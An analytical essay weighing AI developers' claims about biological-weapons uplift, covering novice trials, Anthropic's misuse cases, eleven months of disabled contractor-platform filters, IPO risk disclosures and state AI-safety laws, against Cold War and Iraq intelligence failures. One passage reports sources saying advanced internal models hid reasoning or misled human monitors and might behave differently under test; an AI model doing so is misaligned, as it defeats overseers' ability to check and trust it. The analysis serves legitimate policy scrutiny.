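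Given such mixed results, "cannot rule out" was a fair description. Anthropic was even more tentative in its announcement, writing that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards and might later remove them. The press gave more prominence to the danger. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* opened with the view of the company's chief scientist that the newest models might help would-be terrorists create bioweapons or engineer a pandemic. Both versions are hedged, but only the announcement makes clear how unsettled the evidence was.

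Other developers have given the public less to examine. Ho and Berg counted ten biological tests for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They reviewed eight developers and found no information that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any. The Future of Life Institute listed no trial with human participants for any of the six other developers it compared, though Ho and Berg mention one that Meta had run for an older model. A lack of published results is therefore no evidence that a developer's models are safer.

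Ho and Berg wrote in June 2025, so they did not cover the OpenAI and Google warnings. They concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards. They admitted that on most tests they could do little more than "take what the labs say on trust".

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

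The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants had to work out for themselves which materials and steps they needed.

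The researchers' preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference is far too small to mean anything by itself. Given nine finishers in total, a four-to-five split is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds of finishing. The result is modest evidence against a doubling and stronger evidence against a very large effect.

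The trial was too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the data, they therefore decided to combine all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could thus have cut success by a quarter or more than doubled it.

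There were other signs of a small benefit. On the task of growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Those 21 results are not independent evidence, though, because anyone who completes a late step must have completed the earlier ones.

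The trial may overstate what a novice could do alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It may also understate the danger, because the participants were mostly students paid by the hour, with four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker might work longer and use the models better. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

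The trial is also relevant to what developers could publish. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped pay for it, and the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts approved publication after considering the risks. The public still got the disappointing headline result, along with the group sizes, success rates and intervals.

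The earlier laboratory evidence was much thinner. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory work and saw no sign of uplift, partly because the internet-only group did surprisingly well. A pilot that small could hardly have shown an effect. If the eight were split evenly, and all four with AI had succeeded and only one of the others had, chance alone would produce that result one time in fourteen.

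### Much larger gains on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use AI models and others only the internet. The AI users did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

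In the study, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent with AI, or about 3.4 times. The headline figure is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but the interval given with it, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, and the odds of a correct answer did rise by roughly 4.16 times. The effect is large either way, but a reader could easily take the headline figure to mean four times as many correct answers.

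| Trial | Users | Models | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Groups of 8–10 | Claude 4 models, safeguards removed | Write a plan | Much higher scores with Opus 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, mostly students | Mid-2025 models from three developers, filters off | Laboratory tasks | Core tasks: 5.2 percent with AI, 6.6 without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 non-scientists and 47 people with technical backgrounds | Several 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Questions and programming | Accuracy up from about 5 to over 17 percent |

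The three trials are consistent. AI generally raised scores when people had to produce a text or an answer, but did little for completion rates when they had to handle cells and equipment. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how a task was done. AI did not raise scores on one computer task, for which Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect that this removed the need to search for the paper, which is where AI would have helped.

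Most of the written answers in that study came from ten people, so the result may reflect those ten more than novices in general. Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6 percent of participants with AI had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. They counted everyone whose comments gave no sign of difficulty, which would include someone who met a refusal and did not mention it.

On many of the questions, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. A test of novices therefore measures both what the model can do and how well people use it, and people could get better at using the same model. No public laboratory trial has yet tested a 2026 model, so the small effect found in 2025 is weak reassurance about the models people use now.

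### Warnings about skilled users

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The public trials cannot test these claims, because they studied novices using 2025 models. Outsiders also cannot repeat Anthropic's tests, because the company does not release the version of the model it tested.

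Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offered a different kind of evidence, drawn from what users had asked Claude to do. It described five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

| Research | Why Anthropic was concerned | Claude's part |
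|---|---|---|
| A grant application to alter a virus | The changes could make it more dangerous, and the work was for a military institute | Filters blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit research papers |
| Animal studies of a virus with pandemic potential | The results could help someone make it spread between people | Weeks of help with planning and analysis, from two weaker models |
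| A grant application on how some viruses escape the immune system | The knowledge could help weaken or strengthen a virus | A complete draft in about an hour |
| A catalog of venoms for new medicines | Some of the compounds cause paralysis | Help with the catalog and the design of new compounds |
| Redesigned toxins for a national program | The researcher asked for vague descriptions in progress reports | Help with the design work and the reports |

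Anthropic banned the accounts and withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It said it was also withholding the specific biological agents, although its descriptions name several viruses. The people involved are working scientists, and the company does not assert that they intended harm. It argued that naming them could expose them to harm. This reason for secrecy is separate from any information hazard and applies even if the research was innocent.

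The company also searched 30 days of activity that it linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were "ordinary civilian science", but some had notable potential for misuse. Anthropic did not say how many did, so readers can tell that such institutions use Claude for biology but not how often the work is worrying.

Anthropic could read the conversations directly, which gave it better evidence than most of the analysts who judged Iraq's weapons from photographs and purchases. But the conversations record only what the scientists typed. In two of the cases, Anthropic inferred that laboratory work was under way or that the researchers had the virus, much as Alibek inferred a missile from a planning meeting. Its estimate of how much Claude helped is also its own judgment, and nobody outside the company can compare it with what the scientists would have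 achieved without Claude.

Intent is harder still to judge. Anthropic argues that sophisticated users hide a harmful purpose behind research that looks beneficial, so open malice is usually a sign of an amateur. If so, innocent-looking research is about as likely to come from a careful weapons maker as from an honest scientist, which gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1. Anthropic relies instead on the wider context, such as a link to a military institute or a request for vagueness. Those signs are stronger evidence, but a scientist may also be vague to protect unpublished work. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat as a case of scientists serving a weapons program unknowingly, but Domaradskij doubted that they were unaware, which weakens the comparison.

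Anthropic presented the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers of concern use its models for work with possible military applications, and said they were not evidence of an imminent threat that Claude was making worse. On the day of publication, 10 September, CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). The word "possible" is accurate, but the headline leaves out that the company made no claim of harmful intent.

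The September cases do little to support the earlier warnings. The 2025 warnings were about novices, but the users in these cases already had training, and some had laboratories. None of the five used Mythos 5 or the other models in Anthropic's strongest classes, so the cases cannot confirm the June statement either.

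## Do AI companies gain by inflating biological risk or by playing it down?

A company that warns about its own product seems to be speaking against its interests, which would make the warning easier to believe. Critics of the AI developers think such warnings serve the companies' interests, because saying that a model could help make a biological weapon advertises the model and may lead to rules that hurt competitors. Warnings can both help and hurt the same company, since customers, legislators, investors and judges respond to them differently. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which has published more than its rivals about its tests and mistakes.

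### What a company can gain from alarm

The simplest gain from inflating the risk is publicity. A model that could help a trained team build a weapon must also be a capable scientific assistant, so the warning also advertises the model's abilities. A reputation for caution may attract customers too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). But a frightening warning earns that reputation only if customers also believe that the safeguards work.

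Critics make the more serious charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude, and an alarmed senator called for regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," and said their aim was to regulate open-source models out of existence.

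Both critics had interests of their own. Sacks came from venture capital, and Meta had built its AI strategy on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Neither critic was talking about biology, but LeCun's point applies to it quite well. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer could hardly comply with a rule requiring effective filters. Anthropic keeps its models on its own and its partners' servers, so it would gain from such a rule whether or not the danger was real.

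The charge that large AI companies exaggerate risk to burden competitors with regulation is weaker where small companies are concerned. In its Advanced AI Framework (June 2026), Anthropic proposed that developers test their models for a few catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, publish the results and answer to a government agency with power to act. The rules would cover only highly capable models from very large developers, identified by revenue and spending, so they would bind Anthropic but not a start-up. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist whose work appears alongside the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), complains instead that the big firms' proposals are "tantamount to self-regulation". It is hard to see how both critics could be right about the same rule, because a rule that barely bound the largest firms would do little damage to anyone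 else.

Warnings might also earn a company standing with governments, which want advice from people who understand the danger. That standing did little to protect Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that in February 2026 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court. Anthropic gave up government business to keep its conditions, so it evidently does not always put official favor first. The dispute is not evidence of whether its biological warnings are accurate.

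### What a company can lose

The filters that a developer adds to a model it considers dangerous also refuse some honest customers. "We really don't want to impact customers," Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in May 2025 as the company was settling the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. After releasing Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the company retrained its biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it consulted outside experts and checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful content. The company may only have fixed an oversensitive filter, but it had a commercial reason to loosen the filter either way, and outsiders cannot run the old and new versions side by side.

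Delay costs money as well, especially when competitors do not wait. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to hold back certain models until it had safeguards that could contain them. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that in February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company can therefore judge a danger to be as great as before and do less about it because of what a rival is doing. TIME pointed out that the company judges its own compliance with the policy and faces no outside penalty for breaking it.

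Lawsuits give AI companies reasons both to publicize biological risk and to play it down. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If what the developers knew matters in such a case, the plaintiffs could use any public warning as evidence. Silence is risky too, because American courts can hold a manufacturer liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew about. A cautious lawyer would probably want a warning that is broad enough to serve as notice but too vague to be used as an admission.

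Most of these burdens arise only when a company makes a finding about a model it is selling. It can warn about AI in general, or about models two years away, without having to add filters or delay a release. A developer therefore loses least by talking up the danger of the technology while playing down the danger of its current product. On this reasoning, Anthropic's 2025 statement that it could not rule out a danger from Opus 4 deserves somewhat more weight than its general warnings, because it meant stricter safeguards on a product the company was about to sell.

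For the same reason, findings that a model is *not* over a threshold deserve a closer look. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, agreed, based on the public evidence, but said the decision "inordinately depends" on the subjective judgments of a few experts. The agreement is some reassurance, but a company that chooses the experts and weighs their answers can lean towards the result it wants, possibly without noticing.

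### Eleven months without filters

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, one of a series rating the dangers of its own models. Most coverage led with the rating for misalignment (the danger that models act against their developers' intentions), which the company had raised from "very low" in February to "low". *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) treats a disclosure about biological and chemical weapons as more serious.

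Anthropic first deployed models with biological filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic conceded that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", its label for less sophisticated weapon-makers. A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so anyone looking for a harmful conversation afterwards would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

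The company then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately try to get past the safeguards. That left 62 transcripts out of 133 million exchanges. This small number is reassuring only if the model missed few harmful exchanges, which outsiders can't check because only Anthropic holds the transcripts.

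A company trying to inflate biological risk would be unlikely to reveal that it had left its own filters off, as Anthropic did. The disclosure embarrassed the company and gave its opponents in court something to quote. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was grateful for information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic "did not have to disclose", provided the company was not silently leaving out the worst. An admission against interest shows only that the problem is at least as bad as admitted, as was the case with Lev Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev.

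The admission is a little less damaging to the company than it looks, for two reasons. The company's safety policy, rewritten that February, committed it to publishing such reports, though it still had considerable choice over their contents. It was also preparing to sell shares. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. A failure like this does much less damage if the company reveals it before a listing than if someone else finds it afterwards.

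The lapse is good evidence that Anthropic's safeguards were worse than the public supposed, but it doesn't show that the company thought them unnecessary. It is odd that Anthropic let tens of thousands of loosely vetted people use its models without filters for most of a year if it thought in May 2025 that Opus 4 might help a novice build a weapon. But organizations are often careless about dangers they believe in. Staff at the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk knew what anthrax does, and they apparently still failed to replace a filter.

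### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic made its registration statement, or Form S-1, public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). A Form S-1 must list the risks that could hurt investors, and Anthropic's included biological weapons.

Anthropic says in its public filing that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026) quotes the sentence in full. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but anyone can check its quotation against the filing. Nolan also quotes Anthropic as saying that misuse "in the domain of biology" could do even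 greater harm than the cyberattacks already seen.

American securities law explains much of this language. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company if its registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one that it had to include, even if the mistake was honest. If a catastrophe followed and the price collapsed, investors would ask whether the company had warned them. The company faces no comparable penalty for listing a danger that never occurs, so its lawyers have good reason to list remote dangers along with serious ones. A risk's presence on the list is therefore little evidence that the risk is serious, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

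The length of the list doesn't prove much either. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX's fill 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The difference could mean that Anthropic faces greater dangers or that its lawyers are more cautious. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida specialist on public offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

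The words "have demonstrated" are the most informative part of the sentence because they report something that has already happened. American courts have let investors sue companies that described a problem as a possibility when it had already occurred, which gives lawyers a reason to state past events as past. The sentence is also firmer than "cannot rule out", the company's position on Opus 4. But it leaves out the user, the task and the comparison, so readers cannot tell how much the models help. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports another passage, in which the company warns that safeguards may be circumvented, outdated or inadvertently disabled. Safeguards had already been inadvertently disabled on the contractor platforms, which the August report covers in far more detail.

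Readers disagreed about whether the filing overstated or understated the danger. The headlines were about human extinction. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that it said little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Both objections make sense, since the filing's legal purpose is to describe threats to the value of the company's shares.

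The new shareholders cannot order the company to care less about safety. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest along with profit. Investors' influence comes from the company's need for money. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, at about $895 billion, with about $70 billion due within a year. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Anthropic therefore needs sales to keep growing and investors to remain willing to fund it, and announcing that its best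 model was too dangerous to sell would threaten both.

Employees have a financial stake too. Those other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, while most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year. Anyone who has to wait loses money if bad news lowers the price before they can sell.

A higher valuation also gives the company more to lose from a disaster. Suppose a set of filters would cost $2 billion in lost sales, and a biological attack traced to the model would wipe out the company. In late 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $300 billion, self-interest alone would have justified the filters if the chance of such an attack was above 1 in 150. At its offering price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' stock options and similar claims, which lowers the threshold to 1 in 750. If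 the attack did $15 trillion of harm to the world, the threshold for society as a whole would be 1 in 7,500. The valuations are real but the other figures are hypothetical, and the lost sales would grow along with the company. The company's threshold would still be higher than society's because a company cannot lose more than it owns, and insurance may not cover the rest of the harm. CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

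On the day of the listing, Amodei promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but the promise doesn't show that he does, because an insincere chief executive would have said much the same.

### Who pays for a mistake

Intelligence agencies tend to fear blame for a missed threat more than for a false alarm. AI developers' incentives differ mainly because a false alarm about their own product costs them money.

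| | Intelligence agency | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a false alarm | Mostly people in the accused country, and soldiers if war follows | The developer, the customers it refuses, and rivals if new rules follow |
| Who pays for a miss | The public, and the agency in blame | The victims, and the developer up to what it owns or can insure |
| Who can punish a false alarm | Legislatures and official inquiries with access to the files | Customers and investors, by leaving |
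| Who can punish a miss | The same legislatures and inquiries | Courts, customers and, since the listing, shareholders who sue |

The strike on al-Shifa deprived Sudan of much of its medicine supply and did comparatively little harm to the CIA. A developer that wrongly concludes its own model is dangerous pays for filters and loses customers, so it has less reason than an intelligence agency to raise the alarm too easily. This does not hold when the developer warns about someone else's models or AI in general, because others then bear most of the consequences.

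### Evidence of what insiders believe

A company's motives alone cannot show whether it is exaggerating, because sincere and cynical companies may both profit from the same warning. An action is better evidence that a company believes its warning if a company that did not believe it would rarely take that action.

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, which urged the whole industry to slow down, does not meet that test very well. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had described Anthropic as being in the lead, and an industry-wide slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will not slow down alone, though it will admit outside evaluators whether or not others do. The offer to admit evaluators is the better sign, provided they can publish what they find, because they are the people most likely to notice if a company is inflating or hiding a danger.

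On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced that he was leaving and warned that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, weeks before a listing that would have made it far more valuable. A colleague who remained at the company put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. This is hard to explain as marketing and suggests that the alarm inside the company is real.

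Anthropic published its report on the misuse of Claude, including the biological cases, two days after Coxon's announcement, as WDBO pointed out in an Associated Press story. The company had probably prepared most of the report beforehand, because the cases ran from December 2025 to August, but it could still choose when to publish. Coxon's main concern was that people might lose control of AI, so his departure is weak evidence about biological risk. People can also sincerely believe a threat claim that is wrong, as the American analysts who defended Curveball's false claims seem to have done.

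Staff can also make it harder for a company to play a danger down. The State of AI described the dilemma Anthropic's lawyers faced before the filing. If they used the terms the company's researchers use, they would give plaintiffs and hostile senators a damaging document. If they used milder ones, a senior safety researcher still at the company would be publicly contradicting it. In 2002, officials could cut the State Department's dissent from the public paper on Iraq, but a company cannot easily delete what its employees have posted under their own names.

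Staff protests are more likely to expose a developer that understates biological risk than one that exaggerates it. A researcher who thinks the company is hiding a danger has a moral reason to resign and speak out, while one who thinks the warnings are overblown can stay, keep collecting shares and say nothing.

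## Where does the comparison with intelligence agencies fail?

An intelligence agency reports on what a hostile state is hiding, while an AI developer reports on a product that it built and can test whenever it likes. Some of the developer's claims are therefore easier to check than a claim about a secret weapon. Claims about uplift are harder to check, because uplift is not a physical object that an inspector could find.

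### Testing one's own product

The CIA could not question Curveball before the war, and its case against al-Shifa rested on one soil sample. A developer with a puzzling result, by contrast, can rerun the test, change the questions or pay a second firm to grade the answers, so a mistake that lasts for years in its own tests is harder to excuse than the mistake about Curveball.

Outsiders share little of this advantage. Seismographs around the world recorded Soviet nuclear tests without Moscow's cooperation, but an unreleased model leaves no trace that a rival or a university could detect. The company that built the model also tests it and writes the report.

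The tests may also miss some of what a model can do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of whom said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to human monitors. Their concern was losing control of the models rather than biological weapons. But if a model behaves differently under test, a low score on a biology test is weaker evidence of safety, much as a staged tour of a Biopreparat site was weak evidence about the work done there. Ho and Berg's view that a low score on a written test is reassuring holds only if the test drew out everything the model could do.

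### A question with a moving answer

The existence of the weapons factory at Stepnogorsk was a matter of fact, but the size of a model's uplift has no fixed answer because it depends on what people would have used instead.

Suppose 2 novices in 100 could complete a dangerous task with a search engine, 5 in 100 with older AI models that anyone can download, and 6 in 100 with a new model. The new model adds four percentage points over the search engine but only one over the older models, and a company could honestly report either figure. If the success rate started at 2 percent and five releases in a row each added one point, every release would look only slightly more helpful than the last, but the rate would rise to 7 percent.

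The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, sets a baseline. It defines a "catastrophic risk" partly as expert-level help in creating a biological weapon, but excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot defend its model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answer.

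Claims about AI models also go out of date. A warning about Claude Opus 4 is weak evidence about the models that replaced it, whereas the answer to whether Iraq had mobile laboratories in 2003 will not change.

Company claims are also harder to judge because the intent to attack would come from a user, not the developer. In the Cold War cases, the state that owned the weapon decided whether to use it. A developer can measure what its model can do, but it may never identify the user, so no test of the model can show how likely an attack is.

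### No archive will open

The Kremlin papers confirmed Pasechnik's account after the Soviet Union collapsed. A lawsuit or a leak could similarly open a developer's files, which would show what its staff believed and whether it left out awkward results. The files could settle whether the company exaggerated, but not what an outsider could have done with the model.

Waiting will not settle whether a warning is true either. Suppose someone warns that a model raises the yearly chance of a successful biological attack from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 (both figures are invented). Ten years without an attack would be about 97 percent likely if the warning were true and 99 percent likely if it were false. A person who initially thought the warning 50 percent likely to be true should still think it 49.5 percent likely after those ten years. An attack would raise that to about 75 percent, but investigators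 would still have to ask whether the attacker could have succeeded without the model.

Experiments are the substitute, and researchers can schedule them, unlike the fall of a government. But by the standard formula, a trial needs about 435 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent. That is almost six times as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited.

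How far outsiders can repeat a test depends on how the developer releases the model:

| Type of model | What outsiders can test |
|---|---|
| Open-weight | The model itself, without safeguards, for as long as somebody keeps a copy |
| Released on the company's servers | The model with its filters on, until the company changes or withdraws it |
| Unreleased | Nothing, unless the company invites them |

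Claims about open-weight models are the easiest to check, and outsiders can still check them years later. For other models, a developer could store an unaltered copy of each one it has warned about so that an approved laboratory could repeat the test.

The public may lose access to the most capable models. According to Mills, people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The public would also have no way to test a company's account of an internal model.

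### Secrets that stay dangerous

The need to protect an informant usually ends. The public learned Pasechnik's name five years after he defected, and the Senate Intelligence Committee published much of the evidence on Iraq within two years of the secret estimate. A method for making a virus more dangerous could remain a threat for decades, unless someone develops a good vaccine or treatment. Some of a developer's evidence may therefore never become public, which makes the developer's claims harder to judge.

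A developer needs to hide less than an intelligence agency does. An agency may not even be able to say how many sources it has, because the accused state could use the number to find them. A developer can publish the size of an uplift trial and its scores immediately.

The Illinois act makes this distinction easier to enforce. It lets developers black out parts of the documents they must publish in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. By contrast, the CIA's 2002 White Paper on Iraq left out whole dissents without telling readers. However, the act's exemption for trade secrets can cover facts that would help only a competitor.

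### Who can see the evidence

The Senate Intelligence Committee and the WMD Commission read secret files on Iraq, questioned the analysts and traced reports back to their sources. They did this only after the invasion, but they could investigate whether the claims had been true and whether the agencies had handled them honestly. Nobody has an equivalent role for AI developers.

In the United States, federal oversight is mostly voluntary. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that bills in Congress would require independent audits and tests before release, but none has become law. According to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, no comprehensive federal system requires such checks or gives anyone the authority to stop a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, works with developers by agreement, as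 does Britain's AI Security Institute. The European Union has more power on paper, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and run its own evaluations of general-purpose models.

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes the idea as trusting companies to manage the risk and disclose their evidence while government bodies verify what they say. Most of the dates in this table come from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), which compares the laws of three states.

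| Overseer | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | Overrule managers and hold back a model | Need not tell the public what it learns |
| Reviewers under contract | Examine what the company agrees to show them | The company sets the terms |
| California's emergency office | Receive risk assessments, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days | Relies largely on what companies report |
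| New York State | Receive incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Counts a risk as catastrophic only at 100 victims, against 50 elsewhere |
| Illinois auditors | See all materials reasonably necessary for a yearly audit, from January 2028 | Judge compliance, not how dangerous a model is |
| Illinois attorney general | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Has a right only to a redacted audit report |

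The Illinois auditors will have much the same access as the Iraq inquiries had, including to unredacted documents, but a developer may require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid note-taking. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditors will answer a narrower question than the inquiries did. They will report whether a developer followed its own published framework and the rest of the act's safety section. A company with poor biological tests could pass if it ran them as promised. The 72-hour deadline for a "critical safety incident" would not apply to a test that showed great uplift, because the act's definition covers actual harm and certain failures of control. The state would learn of the result from the summary that the company must publish when it releases the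 model. If the model stays internal, the company must send the state summaries of its risk assessments, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see them.

Another clause in the Illinois act bears more directly on inflation. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The ban should cover exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance, whereas the officials behind the 2002 White Paper faced inquiries but no fines. But the state would have to show that a company's reading of an ambiguous test was unreasonable, and a statement such as "we cannot rule it out" would be very hard to challenge in court.

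California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Under laws signed in September 2026, anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law will have to register, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The laws do not require developers to hire an auditor, but they bar auditors from assigning anyone who was responsible for the same work at the company within the past year. That rule matters because the field has so few experts. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom has also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside the companies. On 18 November California published recommendations for stricter legislation, which *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes as aimed at closing a gap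 in federal oversight.

For now, weak oversight makes companies' claims harder to judge than intelligence agencies' claims. That could change after 2028, because yearly audits would catch some problems before a disaster, whereas the Iraq inquiries began after the invasion.

### What carries over

Many lessons from the weapons cases are about evidence in general, so they apply to companies too. Caveats can disappear between a test report and a headline, as they did between the secret estimate on Iraq and the White Paper. Two trials that use the same questions and graders can share a mistake, as can reports from one informant. A positive test also means little unless we know how often harmless models test positive.

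The most useful parallel is the insider with direct access. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes Shaunna Thomas, who runs the campaign group Guardrails Alliance, arguing that when insiders raise the alarm, "history tells us to listen." The record supports her when insiders describe their own work. Alibek, for example, was right about Biopreparat but unreliable about the missiles.

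Employees of an AI company see firsthand its tests, the internal arguments about them and the state of its safeguards. They do not see uplift, which is how much more a novice elsewhere would achieve with the model than without it. They are therefore good witnesses to whether the company ran the tests it describes, left out results or switched off its filters, but weaker witnesses to how dangerous the model is.

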